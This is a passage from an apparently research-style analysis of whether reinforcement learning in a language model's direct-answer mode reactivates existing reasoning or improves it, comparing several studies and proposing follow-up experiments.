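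Reactivation also doesn't explain why the trained direct mode needed only 9,900 tokens per answer to match the original thinking mode, which used 18,600. Reactivating the old reasoning unchanged should have restored its length too, so training must have made the reasoning more efficient. That is useful whether or not it counts as a new skill, which is partly a matter of definition.

The two findings are compatible if reactivation comes first and improvement follows. Early in training, the quickest way to earn more reward is to bring back reasoning the model already has. Once its direct answers contain long reasoning, rewarding the correct ones is much like ordinary reinforcement learning in thinking mode, and the benefit carries over to thinking mode because the two modes share weights. Direct accuracy made most of its gain in the first two stages of training and thinking accuracy in the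 last, which fits this order. Zhu and colleagues may have stopped training while reactivation was still the main effect, since their 8B model's direct answers still scored 31 points below its thinking mode.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, the original model did not run out of tokens often enough for more efficient thinking to look like better thinking. Raising the limit from 48,000 to 90,000 tokens would have lifted its AIME 2025 score only from 68.3% to 68.5%.

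There is little other evidence about how such training affects thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues report post-training accuracy only for direct mode, even in their appendices. Liu and Honavar found that training moved Qwen3-8B's average activations in thinking mode by only 10% of the distance between the modes, compared with 66% in direct mode. This suggests that thinking mode changed little, but small changes in activations can still alter accuracy.

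Yang and colleagues tested both modes after GRPO in direct mode, with less favourable results. The trained Qwen3 models tended to write excessively long responses in thinking mode, whereas Xu and colleagues found that responses became shorter. The Qwen3 models were also less accurate in thinking mode than models trained with a prompt that starts the answer with "Okay". This comparison is only between trained models, so it doesn't show whether GRPO in direct mode made them less accurate than they were before training.

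The most useful experiment would test one series of checkpoints in both modes, from the untrained model to well past the point where direct accuracy stops rising. With two answers to each of 90 problems, the standard error of a change in thinking accuracy could be as large as 4.6 points, which is too large to detect the gains that Xu and colleagues report. With 32 answers per problem, it would be at most 1.2 points. If thinking accuracy stayed flat while direct accuracy climbed towards it, reactivation would be enough to explain the results. If thinking accuracy began to rise as the direct answers grew long, the two-step account would be right.

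Replacing the trained model's values in the eight mode-related dimensions with the original model's during thinking could then test the cause. If the trained model kept its thinking-mode gain, something other than a stronger push towards thinking would have to explain it. Pass@k would help separate new skill from greater reliability, which means solving more often the problems the original could already solve. If the trained model solves problems that the original could not solve in hundreds of thinking attempts, it has probably learned something new.
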